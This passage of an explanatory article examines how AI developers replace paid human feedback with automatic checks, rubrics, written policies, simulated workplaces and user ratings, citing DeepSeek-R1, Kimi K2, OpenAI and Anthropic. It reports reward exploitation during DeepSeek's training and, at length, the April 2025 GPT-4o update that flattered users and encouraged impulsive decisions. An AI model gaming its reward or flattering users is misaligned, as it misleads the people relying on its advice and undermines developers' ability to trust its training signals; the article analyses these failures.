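The original tests for another set of 7,655 contest problems were not public, so an older DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate new tests. The researchers discarded tests that rejected known correct solutions and kept those that caught known wrong ones. Even the AI-written tests therefore depended on solutions already known to be correct or wrong. A developer who has used up such material must pay for new problems, and Zhu and Kang's assumed price of $100 per sample may then be a better estimate of the cost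 than the price of a preference label.

The checks also limit which tasks a developer can train a model on. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. For the problems it kept, the rules checked only the final answer, so faulty reasoning that reached the right answer earned full reward.

#### What still needed preferences

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was good at mathematics but hard to read, and it sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one answer. Its reward had not discouraged either problem. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers brought back human annotators, who rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural style. A language model used their versions as examples for rewriting more, and people checked the results. The developers also rewarded the model for keeping to one language, which made it slightly less accurate but easier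 to read.

Helpfulness can't be checked against an answer key, so Guo and colleagues trained a reward model on 66,000 preference pairs labelled by DeepSeek-V3, an earlier assistant. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, and the researchers averaged the judgments and dropped pairs with close results. They also balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers across the dataset. They trained a separate safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. In describing this dataset, they don't specify whether people or AI models labelled the answers.

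The developers used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training led the model to exploit them. During that stage, scores on two tests of general helpfulness rose from 62.1% to 87.6% (AlpacaEval) and from 75.6% to 92.3% (ArenaHard), while the mathematics score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. Verifiable rewards had evidently not taught the model everything it needed to score well on the helpfulness tests. But DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the training pairs using ArenaHard's judging instructions, so part of the gain on that test may come from learning to satisfy those instructions.

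For tasks without a reliable check, Guo and colleagues had human annotators create example answers and kept reinforcement learning short. They say that building dependable rewards for tasks such as writing is an open problem.

### Rubrics for answers without a key

A rubric breaks a judgement into parts that an AI judge can check separately. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure medicine. A doctor might write this rubric:

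| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure or weaken some of these medicines | 5 |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist about the specific medicine | 3 |
| Mentions that other painkillers may be more suitable | 2 |
| Tells the user to stop taking the blood pressure medicine | −4 |

The AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and a program adds up the points and divides by 10. An answer that meets the first two criteria gets a reward of 0.8. One that meets all four gets 0.6, because the bad advice subtracts more points than the extra information adds.

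If the doctor takes 30 minutes to write a rubric and five to judge one answer, writing the rubric takes as long as judging six answers. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, so writing a rubric for every prompt may not save any time over ordinary RLHF. The hours fall sharply only if one rubric covers many prompts. Rubrics also let the AI judge apply the doctor's standard directly to each new answer during training, whereas a reward model estimates that standard from past choices.

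#### How Kimi K2 judged itself

Moonshot AI used general rubrics of this kind for its open model, as it describes in *Kimi K2* (2025). Where it could, it used automatic checks like DeepSeek's. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the model wrote several answers and then, acting as a critic, compared them in pairs using three sets of criteria:

- Core rubrics describe what the company wants in any answer. They ask for clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery.
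- Prescriptive rubrics ban particular tricks. An answer must not open by praising the user or the question, and must not explain why it is itself a good answer.
- Moonshot's data team wrote further rubrics for specific kinds of instruction.

The developers used the critic's rankings as the reward in reinforcement learning. Before this stage, the model had learned to judge from a mixture of public and in-house preference datasets. The developers kept updating the critic during reinforcement learning with results from tasks that have checkable answers, hoping that better judgement about mathematics or code would carry over to essays and advice. They also let the model weigh most of the rubrics against its own prior tendencies, so the written criteria do not fully determine its verdicts.

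Moonshot published the text of its core and prescriptive rubrics. The rules penalise hedges such as "I might be wrong" and favour a single clear answer when a user asks for a recommendation. *Kimi K2* warns that the model may overstate its certainty as a result. For example, if someone asks which of two job offers to take and the facts do not settle it, a confident choice can rank above an honest account of the uncertainty.

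People wrote this bias against hedging into the rubric, and the critic applied it to every comparison, whereas a contractor who dislikes hedging affects only their own labels, and other contractors may disagree. But a rubric's bias is easier to find and correct. Moonshot could identify the problem by reading two rules, then rewrite them and score everything again. Finding the same preference in 1.4 million human comparisons would take a study, and correcting it would take new labels.

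By 17 July 2025, more than 3,000 blind votes by users had placed Kimi K2 fifth overall on a public leaderboard and first among open models. Training the model partly on its own verdicts did not make it unpopular, but users were judging the whole model, so the rubrics' contribution can't be isolated from the votes. The votes are also weak evidence about overconfidence, because voters may like confident answers too.

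### Policies that the model reads

In conventional safety training, a company writes a policy, contractors study it and label answers, and the model has to infer the policy from the labels. OpenAI removed the contractors from this process with deliberative alignment, a method it used for its o-series reasoning models. Guan and colleagues described the method in December 2024.

The method starts with a model trained to be helpful. The developers give it a prompt and the relevant part of the safety policy, and it writes out its reasoning and an answer. An AI judge that also has the policy filters out poor examples. The developers then delete the policy from the prompts and train the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without being given them. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a judge with access to the policy scores new answers. The developers hide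 the reasoning from this judge, because rewarding the reasoning directly could teach the model to make it look good.

OpenAI reported that this method required no human-written reasoning or answers. People still had to write the policies, and prompts must be sorted by safety category to match them with the right rules. This is far less work than labelling answers one at a time, but a vague rule can cause more damage. If the model and the judge both apply the same wrong interpretation of a clause, the filter will keep the mistake and the reward will reinforce it.

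Anthropic's original Constitutional AI experiment described the behaviour it wanted in a short list of separate principles. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 is a long document that mostly explains the reasons for its values, alongside a few absolute prohibitions. Anthropic argues that a model that understands the reasons will cope better with situations the writers did not foresee.

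Anthropic says it uses its constitution at several stages of training. Claude models use the document to produce training data, including material that teaches the constitution, conversations in which it is relevant, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers. The rankings are AI feedback, as in the earlier experiments, while the other data replaces examples that people would have written. Anthropic's staff wrote the constitution and took comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. The announcement does not quantify the human feedback the company still uses.

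With policies and constitutions, a few people's decisions replace the judgements of many contractors. This removes most of the noise, because tired contractors no longer misread prompts. It also removes the range of opinion found in a large group of annotators, so the result depends more on how well the writers chose the rules and how the AI judge interprets them.

### Simulated workplaces

Checks and rubrics work for single answers, but developers now also train agents that carry out long tasks with software, and these agents need an environment to practise in. A training environment might contain a copy of an accounting program, a company's invoices, an instruction to close the month's books, and a check on the final balances. An accountant has to plant realistic errors in the invoices and decide which corrected books count as right. The agent can then attempt the task thousands of times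 without anyone watching.

Deeptune, a New York start-up that raised $43 million in March 2026, builds environments that imitate the work of accountants, customer support staff and the engineers who keep software running (Fortune, 2026). Mercor, the large vendor of expert labour, announced in July that it was buying Deeptune (Lazarus, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, 2026). The price is not public. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, had personally invested in the March round and said that the chance to buy the company later was in many ways his main reason for investing (SiliconANGLE, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, 2026). Mercor had already bought Sepal AI, which makes training data and environments, as its lawyers at Orrick announced in *Mercor Acquires Sepal AI* (2026).

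Mercor (2026) argued that leading models can pass almost any exam but stall on the first task an entry-level employee could do, because they lack practice. Mercor plans to combine Deeptune's software with its network of more than five million experts, according to Fenwick, the law firm that represented Deeptune.

#### Fewer hours, or different ones?

Each attempt that an agent makes requires almost no human time. The total human time depends on how many environments a developer needs and how long they stay useful. Under DeepSeek's formula, a task stops being useful once an agent succeeds at it on every attempt, because all the advantages are then zero and the agent learns nothing from it. Someone then has to devise a harder task.

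AI models can do part of this work too. For *Kimi K2*, Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real descriptions of software tools and had models invent over 20,000 more. It then generated thousands of agents, gave them tasks with rubrics, and simulated both the users and the tools. An AI judge kept only the attempts that met the rubric, which left tens of thousands of training examples. Moonshot presents this as a way to produce varied data in bulk. It acknowledged that simulations are not fully realistic, and used real software where accuracy mattered most, especially for programming.

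Mercor advertised five million experts as part of the Deeptune purchase, which suggests that it expects environments to create work for them. Its payments to contractors were still rising in 2026. So far, environments seem to have changed what experts do more than they have reduced the total hours, but neither company has published how many hours an environment takes to build or how long it lasts. An environment helps alignment only if its designers decide to check for qualities such as honesty or restraint.

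### Free ratings and the GPT-4o update

ChatGPT's users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. OpenAI does not pay for these ratings, and about 500 million people used the product each week in spring 2025, so neither price nor speed limits their supply. The ratings are therefore a good test of whether quantity alone can replace paid judgement.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that added a reward signal based on these ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

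OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI withdrew the update because people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and it thought the model's behaviour could harm their mental health or make them emotionally over-reliant.

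#### How the ratings changed the reward

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account in May, it blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings probably contributed, because they can favour agreeable answers.

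A small example shows how this can happen without any fault in the main signal. Suppose the total reward is:

total reward = main reward + w × user-rating reward

If a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main reward but 2 points higher on the user-rating reward, the frank answer has the higher total reward as long as the weight on the user-rating reward, w, is below 0.5. Above 0.5, training favours the flattering answer, even though the main reward has not changed. These numbers are illustrative, because OpenAI has not published its reward weights.

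#### Why the checks missed it

Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had just become part of the reward, so they are poorly suited to detecting a model that has learned to please its raters.

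Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of them named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

Users' approval was a biased measure of what OpenAI wanted. A small group of experienced people gave a better warning than the much cheaper user ratings, even though the group's warning was vague. The effect of the ratings is uncertain because OpenAI made several changes at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. They may work better for showing people where to look for problems than as a score for the model to maximise.

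OpenAI's remedies required more paid human judgement. The company promised to give hands-on testing more weight, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release, which would bring in more free feedback, but staff would have to interpret the comments.

### Missing counts and missing comparisons

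The developers describe their methods in much more detail than the human work those methods use.

| Model | Human work that the developer describes | Amount disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Comparisons and example answers | 1,418,091 comparisons and 27,540 examples |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Rewriting reasoning, checking rewritten examples and other outputs | "Thousands" of early examples, without hours or pay |
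| Kimi K2 | Preference data, rubrics, difficult instructions and starting prompts for safety training | No total for labels or hours |
| GPT-4o | Example answers, user ratings and expert testing | No total for labels or hours |

Without those totals, nobody outside the companies can calculate how much labour a rubric or an automatic check saved. A company may have cut its human comparisons by 90%, or kept them all and added AI feedback. Companies also choose what to publish and are less likely to report methods that failed. OpenAI's candid account of GPT-4o followed a failure that the public had already noticed.

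It is just as hard to tell which part of the training produced a result. DeepSeek reported scores at each stage of training, which are more informative than a single final score, but the last stage combined automatic checks, a language reward and preference rewards. Moonshot changed the data, the rubrics and the critic within one training process. To measure what human labels still contribute, a developer would have to train the same model with and without them, which is expensive for a model of this size.

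A model can also benefit from human labels its developer did not pay for. Guo and colleagues found that some web pages in their initial training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They had not added these answers deliberately, but they acknowledge that DeepSeek's base model may have indirectly acquired knowledge from OpenAI's models. OpenAI had trained its models with human feedback, so some of its labellers' judgements may have influenced even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reinforcement learning used no preference labels.
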